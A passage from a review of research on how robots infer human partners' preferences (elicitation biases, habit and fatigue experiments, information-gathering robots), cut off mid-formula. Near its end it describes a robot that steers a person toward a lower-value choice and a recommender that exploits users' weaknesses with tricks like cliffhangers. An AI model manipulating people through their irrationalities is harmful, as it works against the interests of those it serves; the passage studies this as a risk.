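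In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and software caught moving targets for a shared score. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five software partners, rated both and said which they preferred. They did this once with up to 5 targets on the screen and once with up to 15. The table shows how often people chose each partner over the one they compared it with.

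| Partner | How it played | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no account of the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoided targets the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but kept to the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but waited before acting | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

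When there were few targets, teams with the Ignorant partner scored highest, yet people rarely chose it. Teams with Omit scored almost as well, so a partner could be considerate without lowering the team's score much. People also tended to prefer partners whose individual scores were close to their own. A robot that learned only to maximise the team's score would therefore have missed much of what people wanted from it, even though the researchers had told people to aim for a high team score.

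In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) let people state their preferences aloud. Fourteen participants each worked with a robot arm to assemble two figures from 14 coloured pieces. They could place whichever available pieces they liked and give the robot instructions such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". A language model converted each request into a penalty for every piece, which was 0.01 if the person wanted the robot to place it, 100 if she wanted to place it herself, and 1 if she had not said.

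The robot multiplied this by a second number, which was higher for pieces closer to her hand, and took the available piece with the lowest product. Suppose the second number is 0.9 for a nearby piece and 0.3 for a distant one. The robot would normally take the distant piece. If she asks it to place the nearby one, the product for that piece falls to 0.009 and the robot takes it instead.

The language model interpreted every request correctly. People placed 8.7 pieces on average, and no two worked the same way. In a second condition, the system assigned pieces to both the person and the robot, and it gave most people nearly the same ones. Twelve people preferred the first condition, one preferred the second, and one liked both equally.

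The spoken requests were about how to divide the task, while the final choice was about how the robot system should treat people. Merlo and colleagues changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether people liked giving instructions or just being free to pick their own pieces. They also required everyone to make at least one request before starting, and some people may have had no preference until then.

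### How an answer can mislead

The wording of a question can change which preference a person reports. "Do you want the red block?" may lead her to think about the long reach to the blue one, but asking her to imagine both blocks in her hand removes the reach from the question. How researchers show the options may matter too. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) tested this by asking the same people identical questions about a robot's route, in virtual reality and in two kinds of flat view.

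Asking people what a robot is like may also reveal little about whether they want it. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 people prepared a tray of supplies in a simulated hospital, once with a robot that followed them around and kept offering help, and once with a more reserved robot. They rated the first robot as more intrusive (2.88 versus 1.91 on a five-point scale), but 14 people preferred it, 15 preferred the second, and three were undecided. Some people who preferred the first robot agreed that it was intrusive but liked the company.

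The order in which participants met the robots could also have affected their preferences. Half met the intrusive robot first, and 16 of the 29 who stated a preference chose the robot they met second. That is too close to half to suggest an order effect, although a study this small could miss a modest one.

People may not yet know what they think of something unfamiliar. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (2026), six people rated a painting robot as it tried different settings. Their ratings went up and down at first, then rose almost to the maximum. The robot may have found settings they liked, but they may also have become used to working with it. Memory can be a problem too. In a pilot study for *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024),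 people who were ranking robot movements asked for a way to refer back to earlier ones.

A person may also praise a robot to be polite to the people who built it. Asking her to compare two robots helps if she is equally polite about both, but not if she can guess which one the researchers hope she will prefer. The participants in Merlo and colleagues' study were students and staff at the researchers' own institute, so they could probably recognise the new system easily.

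A sincere answer may also stop being true. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, points out that people's preferences for working with a robot can vary even within one interaction. Someone who wants frequent help in the first ten minutes may find it irritating an hour later. Researchers should compare the latent from each part of a session with what the person says during that part.

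### Whether to trust choices or reports

Economists who rely on revealed preferences prefer watching what people choose to asking them, because a choice can have consequences that an answer to a questionnaire doesn't. McDonald and Gonzalez's participants had to play their last round with the partner they picked, and poor teamwork would have reduced their bonus. Mayer and colleagues' participants only had to say which partner they preferred.

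People can also be mistaken about themselves. According to Schrum and colleagues, earlier research by Basu and colleagues found that people wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they *thought* they drove, which was often not how they really drove. Someone who sincerely asks for a car that drives like her may therefore dislike an accurate copy of her driving.

Supporters of self-reports can reply that a person whose arm is too weak to reach the blue block can still say she wants it, and can describe outcomes the robot has never offered her.

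Mayer and colleagues found that people's ratings predicted which partner they would choose 84% of the time with few targets and 81% with many. Scores and other measures of play, such as how often the software took a target the person was pursuing, predicted their choice 62% of the time in both cases. But people gave the ratings and made the choice one after the other, and calling a partner fun is close to stating a preference for it. The measures of play were also only a few summary numbers, so a latent learned from the whole game might have predicted people's choices better.

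Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to people's reports of what they want, because answering a question is an action too. To learn anything from the answer, researchers have to assume that people usually try to tell the truth. That is more plausible than assuming that every reach reveals a preference.

Choices and reports are most useful together because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. A weak arm affects which block a person picks up, while politeness is more likely to affect what she says. If she picks the block she says she wants when both are within easy reach, that is stronger evidence of a preference than her choice or her answer alone, though a lifelong habit of choosing red could still affect both.

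Repeating a question or a choice shows how consistent a person is. In *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024), people chose the handshake that the robot had learned for them over slightly altered versions in 71.5% of trials. If everyone made each choice independently at that rate, a person would answer a repeated comparison the same way only 59% of the time. Some inconsistency is expected when the options are so similar, and it does little harm because either handshake would probably suit the person.

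The consistency of people's answers also limits how well any latent can predict them. Suppose people rate the colours twice, a week apart, with the questions reworded and reordered, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64. If their preferences have not changed and the errors are random, even a latent that represented those preferences perfectly would correlate at only √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. The researchers should therefore judge a correlation of 0.6 against a maximum of 0.8, not 1.

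Researchers can check a robot's model by showing people what it has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), participants answered eight questions about which of two robot movements they preferred, with "I don't know" as a third option. The robot then performed the movement it had rated best for them, and they said whether it matched what they had originally wanted. The same check works whether the robot learned from answers, choices or a latent.

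But a polite or easily pleased person may approve of anything the robot shows her. To allow for this, the researchers could also show her the movement the robot learned for somebody else, without telling her which is which. If she approves of both equally, her approval is poor evidence that the robot has learned what she in particular wants.

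## Experiments that change one cause of behaviour at a time

People who say they want blue towers may also be stronger or better practised than people who want red ones, so a latent can predict their answers without representing what they want. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one cause of a single person's behaviour and recording the effect on her latent. They change only the person or her situation and leave the network alone, unlike researchers who edit a latent directly.

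### What should move and what should stay still

An estimate of how much a person wants blue should rise when she wants blue more, but stay the same when only her skill, habits, fatigue or attention change. A latent variable that predicts her behaviour well should change whenever that behaviour does, unless the robot can see the reason elsewhere, such as in the positions of the blocks.

The rule applies to the estimate, not to every number in the latent. When a partner practises the long reach, both numbers in the rotated latent change, but their sum, which encodes her goal, stays the same. Researchers should therefore train a probe for the preference before the experiment and keep it fixed throughout.

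The clearest comparison is between two causes of the same change in behaviour. Suppose a partner takes blue 80% of the time. In one session, the researchers cut her payment for blue until she takes it only 40% of the time. In another, they keep the payment the same and tire her arm until she takes blue at that same 40% rate. A latent that stores only how often she takes blue will change equally in both sessions, whereas a preference estimate should change only in the first, provided that tiredness hasn't changed what she wants.

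Researchers can also change a human partner's goal without changing her behaviour. If each extra 10 cm of reach takes one unit off a block's value, they could make the blue block worth two units more to her and move it 20 cm farther away. She should then choose as before, but an estimate of her preference for blue should rise. It can rise only if the robot records the distances as well as her choices.

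We need tests in which the latent should change as well as tests in which it should stay the same, because a latent that never changes would pass all of the second kind. SAIL's latent, for instance, would hardly change if the person were tired for one lap.

### Two latents, two results

Suppose researchers read a "wants blue" score from each of two latents. The table shows how far each score falls, in standard deviations across people, when the researchers make blue less valuable and when they tire the person instead.

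| Latent | Fall when the goal changes | Fall under fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Score A responds to goals, but when it falls, a robot can't tell whether the person has stopped preferring blue or is tired. Latent A may still predict her next block very well, since both changes affect which one she takes. It may also contain information about her preference that this score doesn't separate from fatigue. Suppose another number in the latent rises by 0.8 under fatigue and doesn't respond to goals. Adding it to the score gives a new score that falls by 0.9 when the goal changes and stays the same under fatigue. The researchers would then have to test the new score on other people, because they chose it to fit this result.

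Score B is much better evidence of a preference, as long as the person really was tired. If fatigue changed her choices as much as the new payments did, the score hardly changed even though her behaviour did. But if she barely tired, almost any score would have stayed the same. The result also doesn't show how the score responds to other causes. For example, it might fall by 0.9 when the robot's arm hides the blue block.

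A small change is hard to measure precisely. With 25 people and a standard deviation of 1 in their individual changes, the 95% confidence interval around B's 0.1 would run from about −0.3 to 0.5. With 100 people, it would run from about −0.1 to 0.3. A small study that finds "no significant effect of fatigue" may therefore have missed a substantial one.

### Manipulations for the tower task

Each cause has a fairly simple manipulation at the tower table, and each manipulation can change something else as well.

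| Cause | What researchers could do | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay more for one colour, or announce that a colour no longer counts | She may follow the instruction without caring about the outcome |
| Skill | Let her practise the long reach, or give her awkward tongs | Practice can also build a habit, and tongs add effort |
| Habit | Have her take red hundreds of times, then make red worthless | The repetition may not create a habit |
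| Fatigue | Have her lift weights before she builds | She may start to want an easier afternoon |
| Attention | Give her a second task, or hide the blue block | A second task can also tire or annoy her |

The simplest way to control a participant's goal is to assign it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants saw a robot arm's current movement beside a target movement, which the researchers had computed from their own reward function. Participants corrected the robot in words, and after a series of corrections its learned reward function came to match the assigned one. This shows that a learned estimate can follow an assigned goal, although the robot learned features and a reward from corrections and demonstrations rather than learning a latent by predicting a partner. To test whether the estimate responds selectively to the goal,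 an experiment would also have to tire or distract participants while keeping the target the same.

### Making an outcome worthless

*Outcome devaluation* is a standard psychological test of whether a goal or a habit drives an action. A person or animal first learns an action that earns a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward worthless. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the original version with rats. After moderate training, a rat that has eaten its fill of food pellets presses the lever for them less often. After long training it keeps pressing, so the researchers conclude that the surroundings trigger the action regardless of the pellets' value. The rats receive no pellets during the test, because otherwise they could learn during it that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

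At the tower table, the test would clearly separate a predictor from a preference estimate. If a partner keeps reaching for red after red has stopped counting, the predictor should still forecast red, but the estimate of how much she wants red should drop.

Producing the habit is difficult. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in people through repetition, and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent mild electric shocks to their wrists. A square on one side of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students practised with each warning twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student. Responses to that wrist's warning fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer practice made no clear difference.

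The second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each warning. Responses to the harmless warning fell by 79%, and the group with the most practice adjusted as well as the group with the least. In the third, 43 people learned which key earned which coin, practising some responses 32 times and others 160 times, before a "stock market crash" turned certain coins into losses. The other two experiments repeated the only published study that had succeeded, in which people pressed keys for snacks over three days. Practice didn't produce stronger habits in any of the experiments.

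These experiments measured key and pedal presses, not a learned latent, but they matter for anyone who plans to test one. If a partner takes red 160 times and the preference estimate doesn't change, researchers can't conclude that the estimate ignores habit, because she may not have formed one. Changing people's goals looks easier, since telling them in the same experiments that an outcome had lost its value changed their behaviour a great deal within minutes.

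### When the manipulation fails for some people

A person who keeps working for an outcome after it has been devalued may not have taken in the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested this with 107 students who pressed keys to collect pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same money. One group trained for one day and the other for three days. The researchers then told the students that one of the two pictures would now lose them money, and asked how pleasant each picture was.

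Longer training again did not make people more habitual. A statistical method for finding groups in data identified 71 people who clearly adjusted and 36 who adjusted much less. Of the 52 people with three days' training, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with only 31 of the 55 with one day's. The people who adjusted less also rated the loss-making item as more pleasant than the others did, and across the whole sample, the gap between a person's two ratings correlated at 0.32 with how much they adjusted. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations of the same kind, 0.20 and 0.28, in data from two earlier studies, which had devalued snacks by having people eat until they were full and had interpreted continued responding as habit.

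A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the differences between people, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it doesn't show that every apparent habit was a misunderstanding. But most participants had understood that the item was now worthless, so a check based on the group average would have missed those who hadn't. For the tower task, researchers should ask each partner what a red block is worth immediately before the test, and analyse separately anyone who gives the wrong answer.

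Some methods seem to create habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game-like phone app that people used in their daily lives. The longer they trained, the less they changed their behaviour when a reward lost its value, although the most engaged users tended to remain goal-directed despite more training and more rewards. Oh and Collins produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour, but had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30% in the next. They had not yet checked whether their task agrees with other tests of habit.

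Time pressure can also expose habits that people would otherwise suppress. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people practised responses for 4 or 20 days and then learned new responses to the same signals. They fell back on the old responses only when they had very little time to prepare. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in which 60 people chose actions that sometimes agreed with a practised sequence and sometimes conflicted with it, so the researchers could measure the influence of goals and habits at once. A robot could similarly signal its partner to start reaching within half a second on some rounds and let her take her time on others.

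### Practice and awkward tools

Practice can be a good way to change skill even when it doesn't create a habit. In de Wit and colleagues' experiment with noises, people who practised over two days responded correctly 94.4% of the time by the end of training, compared with 85.9% for people who had only four trials per warning. But the two groups adjusted equally when one warning became harmless. Practice had made people more accurate without detectably changing habit, as a test of a preference estimate requires. It would be worth checking that practice hadn't also made the task more enjoyable.

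Giving the partner an awkward tool is quicker and easier to reverse. She could build with tongs in one round and with her hands in the next, so the two conditions don't differ in how much practice she has had. The estimate of how much she likes blue should stay the same even if she drops half the blue blocks she picks up with the tongs.

Whether this counts as a change in skill depends on the definition. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* assumes that a person's skill transfers between similar tasks, while its effect on her behaviour depends on the setting. On that view, the tongs lower her performance but not her skill, so a SAIL-style skill estimate should not change either, if the network receives information about the tool. The definition doesn't matter for testing a *preference* estimate, which should stay the same whether the tongs change her skill or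 only her performance.

### Tiring a person without changing her mind

Researchers usually vary fatigue in human–robot collaboration by changing how much the robot does. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), each participant did prefabricated construction tasks twice in one visit, once with a robot's help and once entirely by hand, while the researchers tracked how strained the participant felt. Half of the participants began with the robot and half without it, which matters because people start the second session still tired from the first. The robot also stayed in the workspace during the manual session, so its presence alone could not explain a difference between the sessions.

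However, changing the robot's share of the work can affect more than strain. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a polishing task in which a high level of assistance let people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of their surroundings. If a latent changed between high and low assistance, researchers couldn't tell whether it was responding to fatigue or attention. Having people lift weights in another room before the tower task would avoid this problem, because the robot could behave the same way in both conditions. Neither the construction study nor the polishing experiments measured a learned partner latent.

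Fatigue can also change a partner's goals, because a tired partner may sincerely want to finish quickly. To check whether this has happened, the researchers could hand her any block she asks for. The robot's estimate of what she wants should have changed if she no longer minds about the colour, but not if she still builds in blue.

This could reverse the conclusion about the two latents. Suppose that after the exertion, an independent measure of how much people want blue also falls by 0.8 standard deviations. Score A fell by the same amount, so it would be accurate, and score B would have missed a real change in what people want. Researchers should therefore compare a score with an independent measure of the goal instead of assuming that fatigue doesn't change the goal.

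### Distracting a person

Distraction is easy to produce, but its effects overlap with those of intention. *CoCAtt* (2021), a set of recordings of where drivers look, covers both. Drivers' intended manoeuvres shifted their gaze, especially towards the edges of the scene. Distraction had a weaker effect, drawing their gaze towards the centre of the road and away from the rear-view mirror. A robot that tracks its partner's gaze has a similar problem, since she may ignore the far end of the row because she is distracted or because nothing there interests her.

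Distraction can also change how people behave without changing what they want. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), people passed a robot in a hallway, and distracted people walked more slowly. When the robot used "legible" motion, which makes it easier to see where it is going, people accelerated less sharply, and by a similar amount whether or not they were distracted. The undistracted results came from an earlier study by the same researchers, so other differences between the two studies could have hidden an effect of distraction on how people responded to legible motion. The study measured how people and the robot moved and what people thought of the robot, but it did not measure any latent variable representing the partner in a robot's model.

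One driving experiment did measure a learned latent, though only with simulated drivers. *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (DeCastro, Gopinath et al., 2022) describes four types of driver, which combine high or low distractibility with high or low caution. Distracted drivers kept repeating their last action, while cautious drivers treated other vehicles as larger than they were and so kept farther away. The researchers then trained a two-dimensional latent on the drivers' behaviour as they merged onto a highway.

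Without labels, the latent separated the driver types poorly. The average separation was 435 on a measure that rises as groups become more distinct. It was 4,940 when the researchers labelled the driver type for a fifth of the data, and 2,872 when they labelled preferences instead. Even with type labels, the latent did not clearly distinguish confident from cautious drivers among those who were usually attentive. DeCastro and colleagues suspected that merging gave these drivers too few chances to behave differently.

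Crossing two causes in this way is a good way to test selectivity, because it shows whether a latent responds to one cause at each level of the other. But the "preference" in this study was a liking for the car's alerts, and the researchers assumed that cautious drivers had it and confident ones didn't. A latent that encoded only caution would therefore have separated the preferences perfectly. The researchers also showed examples of the simulated driving to 500 people, and their ratings broadly confirmed that it looked distracted or cautious as intended. These ratings support the simulation, but they can't show whether cautious people want alerts.

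### Robots that test their partners

A robot can run small experiments itself. Suppose its model gives a 50% chance that a partner has overlooked the blue block behind the robot's arm and a 50% chance that she is too tired to reach for it. Sliding the block towards her wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, since she would probably take it in either case. The robot could instead lift its arm and leave the block where it is. Suppose she would then take the block 90% of the time if she had overlooked it and 20% of the time if she is tired. The probability that she had overlooked it would rise from 50% to 82% if she takes it and fall to 11% if she doesn't.

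Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a self-driving car that chooses actions by this kind of calculation. It measures its uncertainty by *entropy*,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible explanations and p is the probability of each. The car then favours actions that it expects to reduce H the most. In the tower example, H starts at 1. Lifting the arm reduces it to about 0.6 on average, while sliding the block leaves it at 1. The action that would help the partner most is thus the one that teaches the robot least, and a designer has to decide how to trade one against the other. Sadigh and colleagues add a term for the car's ordinary objectives, including safety.

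Eight drivers encountered the car in a simulator while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The car edged into the driver's lane, braked in front of the driver or crept into an intersection. Attentive drivers tended to slow down or keep their distance, while distracted ones reacted less. On average, the system estimated a 66% probability that a driver was attentive when the driver was watching the road, and 34% when the driver was playing the game. Its estimates were more accurate when the car chose actions to test the driver than when it only observed.

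This experiment manipulated people's attention, but the car compared two driver models that the researchers had prepared, rather than using a learned latent. The researchers learned the weights of a general reward function from recorded driving, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions by hand to represent a distracted driver. The model therefore represents a person playing a phone game as caring less about crashing. That may be good enough for deciding whether to pull out in front of her, but it is wrong about what she wants. A car that used this model to plan a route for her as a passenger might choose a riskier one.

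Later systems share some of these limits. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot steers the interaction towards situations where the person's next action will reveal the most about her goal. It relies on policies that its designers specify for each possible goal, and it doesn't yet handle goals that change partway through. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) tested a similar idea with simulated drivers, and assumed that the driver doesn't change while the car is testing her.

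### When the robot changes the person it measures

Real people may well change when a car keeps testing them. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a defensive driver could become more aggressive, and they did not ask whether people would accept such tests. If she starts to push ahead, the car's estimate of her may be accurate, although the same estimate would have been wrong before the tests began.

A robot's control mode can change a person's physical state even when it isn't meant as a test. One mode in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) gave participants full control over the robot's movements. They rated it the safest, but it also left them more physically tired. If latents differed between that mode and another, the difference could be due to fatigue.

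The problem is harder to avoid with LILI, which Xie and colleagues designed to influence its partner. Suppose the researchers lower the value of blue blocks, the latent changes, and the robot responds by holding out red blocks. The partner then takes more red blocks, partly because they are now in front of her, and the latent changes again. The overall change in the latent reflects both her new goal and the robot's help.

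The researchers could break this loop by recording the latent without letting the robot act on it. The robot would follow the same script before and after the change, so any difference in the latent must come from the person or from chance. However, a scripted robot may move in ways that were absent from the encoder's training data. It would be sensible to run the experiment both with and without the script, and to distrust a score that is selective only when the robot acts on the latent.

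### A result in one task may not carry over

Two reasonable tests of the same cause can give different results. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups the same six days of training, in which people learned whether to telephone or cycle to each of four organisations and earned pictures of faces or landscapes for their responses. After 1,440 trials, 29 people learned that one kind of picture had lost its value, so they should stop responding to the organisations linked to it. Another 28 learned that two of the organisations now required the opposite response. Both groups had to respond when a tone sounded, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

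When people had to switch responses, they gave the old response 28 percentage points less often in the longest time window than in the shortest. When they had to hold back, they responded to the worthless outcome about 6 points more often in the longest window, although two people who did the opposite of what they were told accounted for much of the rise. Rafei and colleagues also used an index that corrects for how often people responded overall, where 0 means complete adjustment to the change and 1 means none. From the shortest window to the longest, the index fell by 0.41 in the switching task but only 0.06 in the holding-back task.

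Forgetting may explain part of the difference. In the group that had to hold back, accuracy at matching pictures to organisations fell from 93% on the first day to 79% on the last, and people who remembered less tended to adjust less. The researchers corrected these mistakes before the test, but a person who has only just relearned a pairing may not be able to use it in half a second.

Habit could therefore affect a preference estimate in a task that requires holding back but not in a switching task. Robot researchers would need to test at least two tasks before claiming that a score is unaffected by habit, and the same applies to skill, fatigue and attention. Without adjusting the probe they trained at the tower table, they could repeat the experiments while the partner fills a shelf with coloured boxes. If the score changed only with her goal at the table but also fell with fatigue at the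 shelf, a designer could still use it for tower building.

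## When prediction is enough and when a robot needs to know preferences

If a score falls both when a partner is tired and when her goal changes, it is a poor measure of what she wants. How much that matters depends on how the robot uses the score. The robot might use a partner latent to stay out of her way, help her or influence what she does.

### The same record in three jobs

Suppose a tired person takes the near block in 80% of rounds and the far block in the rest. The near block is worth 6 to her. The far block would be worth 10 if someone else carried it, but the effort of fetching it herself reduces that by 5.4, to 4.6. With a precision of 1, the noisily rational formula gives log-odds of 6 − 4.6 = 1.4 for the near block, or a probability of 80%.

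A second person doesn't mind the effort. The near block is worth 6 to her too, but the far one is worth only 4.6, whoever carries it. Her log-odds are also 1.4, so the two people's choices produce the same record. The table shows how much each person loses compared with getting the block she values more.

| What the robot does | Tired person | Person who prefers the near block |
|---|---|---|
| Works at the far end of the row | Gets in her way in 20% of rounds | Gets in her way in 20% of rounds |
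| Carries the near block to her | She loses 4 | She loses nothing |
| Carries the far block to her | She loses nothing | She loses 1.4 |

To stay out of the way, the robot only needs to know which space to leave free, and it can work that out from the 80% figure. When the robot does the carrying, copying the predicted choice is right for one person but makes the other person 4 units worse off in every round.

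A robot can influence her choice while knowing even less about what she wants. Suppose the robot earns a reward whenever the tired person uses a green block, which is worth 5 to her. If green and the block worth 10 were both within easy reach, she would take green less than 1% of the time. If the robot puts green beside her and leaves the other block at the far end, she takes green 60% of the time. The robot could discover by trial and error that this placement increases her use of green, without learning that green is worth half as much to her as the other block.

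### The case for predicting without goals

Drivers at a crossing only need to know that a pedestrian will probably walk when the light changes, not where she is going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with ROTE, a system in which a language model writes short computer programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. ROTE then weights each program by how well it fits that behaviour.

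If a program predicts an action, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are six possible actions, and two programs start with equal weight. After five moves, one program has been right every time and the other has been right only three times. Their likelihoods are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.9³ × 0.02² = 0.0003, so the first program has almost all the weight.

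Ten people acted out routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise. ROTE predicted their moves better than both a network trained to imitate behaviour and a system that inferred goals and beliefs, and about as well as human observers. Jha and colleagues also moved scripted agents to new surroundings. The programs ROTE had inferred in the old surroundings still predicted the agents better than the alternatives, although less accurately than before. This is strong evidence against the objection that prediction without goals fails as soon as conditions change.

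However, the researchers had given the participants their routines, and people pursuing their own goals may behave less regularly. Human observers were also much better than ROTE at anticipating some tasks, including one with an obvious goal, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A program can include such a goal, for example taking toys to chairs, but it would not show whether the person would be glad if a robot took the toys there first.

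Even a robot that only has to avoid or meet people may not benefit from the most lifelike model of them. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with eight models of drivers and six models of people handing over objects, then tested each robot with separately fitted versions of all the models for its task. No measure of resemblance to recorded human behaviour reliably identified the model that trained the best robot. In the handover task, one common measure gave its best score to the worst model for training in nearly every version of the test.

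In the driving task, a car trained with a standard driver model scored 26.9 when tested with the same kind of driver, and cars trained with five of the other models scored higher in the same test. Some of the useful training partners drove badly and often crashed, which may have taught the cars to cope with difficult situations. But drivers that moved at random crashed even more, and cars trained with them performed poorly. Jiang and colleagues did not test any robots with real people, so these results are more about which partner to train with than how useful an accurate forecast is during a task.

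### When goals make better predictions

Modelling goals can also help with prediction. In an early comparison, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested two ways to predict a simulated driver in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. A "black-box" network learned directly how the driver responded to the robot car's plans. A goal-based model assumed that the driver was maximising a reward and learned how much weight she put on making progress, avoiding collisions and staying in her lane. They also tested a robot that learned how to act without modelling the driver.

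The robot car started in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. To do well, it had to merge into the left lane in front of the human driver, who would slow down to make room. Both models began with data collected when the driver was alone on the road. The goal-based car could merge in front from the start, because a driver who wants to avoid collisions will respond to a car that moves into her lane.

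The black-box car didn't predict this response, so it waited for her to pass. Collecting more data from its own driving didn't help, because a car that always waits gets no examples of drivers making room for it. It matched the goal-based car only when the researchers added examples from the best possible robot policy, and it needed about ten times as much data. The robot with no model of the driver needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still did worse.

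This first test favoured the goal-based model because the simulated driver chose her actions exactly as the model assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore tried eight other drivers, including one with blind spots, one who planned only a single step ahead and one who panicked when a car came close. The goal-based car still did well, but partly by luck. It merged in front of an aggressive driver because it wrongly predicted that she would slow down, and the merge happened to help the car later, beyond the few steps it could plan. The goal-based model also tended to do better when the researchers trained models with the original driver and tested them with the new ones.

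Swamy and colleagues designed the merging task after an earlier one proved uninformative. In the earlier task, the robot drove up behind a person to make her change lanes. Most wrong predictions still had her moving aside, so they led to the right plan anyway. Whether a robot needs an accurate model of people therefore depends on whether different predictions would change what it does.

Later work describes a similar trade-off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) points out that a model trained to imitate people behaves like them only in the kinds of situations found in its data. It tests a model for *Overcooked* that first chooses a task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and then a movement. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recommends imitation when data are plentiful and conditions are familiar, and otherwise recommends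 stronger assumptions about how people choose.

The two approaches can also work together. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), an imitation model fitted people's behaviour much better than a model that assumed they acted optimally. Adding an estimate of people's beliefs raised the accuracy of the data-driven predictions from 61% to 73%.

None of this shows that a goal-based model correctly infers what a person wants. In the merging task, the robot used the driver's inferred goals to increase its own reward. It needed to predict that she would brake, and it could have done so equally well if she braked out of habit.

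### Helping with an unknown goal

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor may help very little if it can only help by doing what the person was about to do. The researchers trained a software assistant to help people build houses in a game based on *Minecraft*. Only the person could see the plan of the house. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant couldn't consider them one by one.

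One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action and took that action itself when it was confident in the prediction. A simulated builder took about 245 actions working alone and only about five fewer with this assistant. Further training on recordings of an expert human helper made no real difference.

Another assistant estimated which block belonged in each place and used those estimates to choose its actions. It saved about 65 actions and built roughly a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on the expert's recordings and 4.0 for a human expert.

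This is good evidence that inferring a goal can make an assistant far more useful, but the assistants differed in other ways. The successful one received the true house plans during training and learned by planning ahead. An assistant trained with a simpler method on the same kind of game, with the same reward, hardly helped. The researchers also assigned the houses, so the assistant never had to work out whether a player wanted the house she was building.

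Accurate prediction still mattered. Two models that assumed players were nearly optimal built houses much faster than people did and predicted people's actions poorly. The researchers trained their final assistant with a simulated person that combined imitation with planning.

A robot may also be able to help without inferring a person's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that the robot increase her *empowerment*, or how much her actions affect what happens later. The method measures this as the information her current action gives about future states. If she can reach only one block, her choice makes no difference, and the measure is 0 bits. If the robot brings a second block within reach and she takes each half the time, the measure is 1 bit.

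In three *Overcooked* kitchens, a robot trained this way scored higher with a simulated partner than one that tried to infer the partner's reward. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, the reward-inferring robot scored 39, and a robot that moved at random scored 69, so inferring a goal badly can be worse than moving at random.

By this measure, though, putting both blocks beside the tired person would make things worse, even though she would be better off. Her current choices, 80% near and 20% far, carry about 0.72 bits. With both blocks beside her, she would take the one worth 10 about 98% of the time, so her choice would carry only about 0.13 bits. The measure falls because it depends on what she actually does, and she would nearly always do the same thing. The paper proves that empowerment supports a person's average reward under certain conditions, including that her possible goals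 are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. It also acknowledges that a person may want something that limits her later options, such as having a child, and that the method has not been tested with real people.

### Exploiting errors without knowing preferences

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system that knows how people err but not what they want is especially dangerous, because it can achieve its goals only by exploiting their irrationalities. A system that knows only their preferences has to offer them something they value in exchange for what it seeks.

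They illustrate this with a simulated service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a point if she watches to the end. Five numbers describe what she likes, and five describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on her. Each video has ten matching numbers. Δ_R is the distance between the video and her likes, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and her weaknesses. The model then sets

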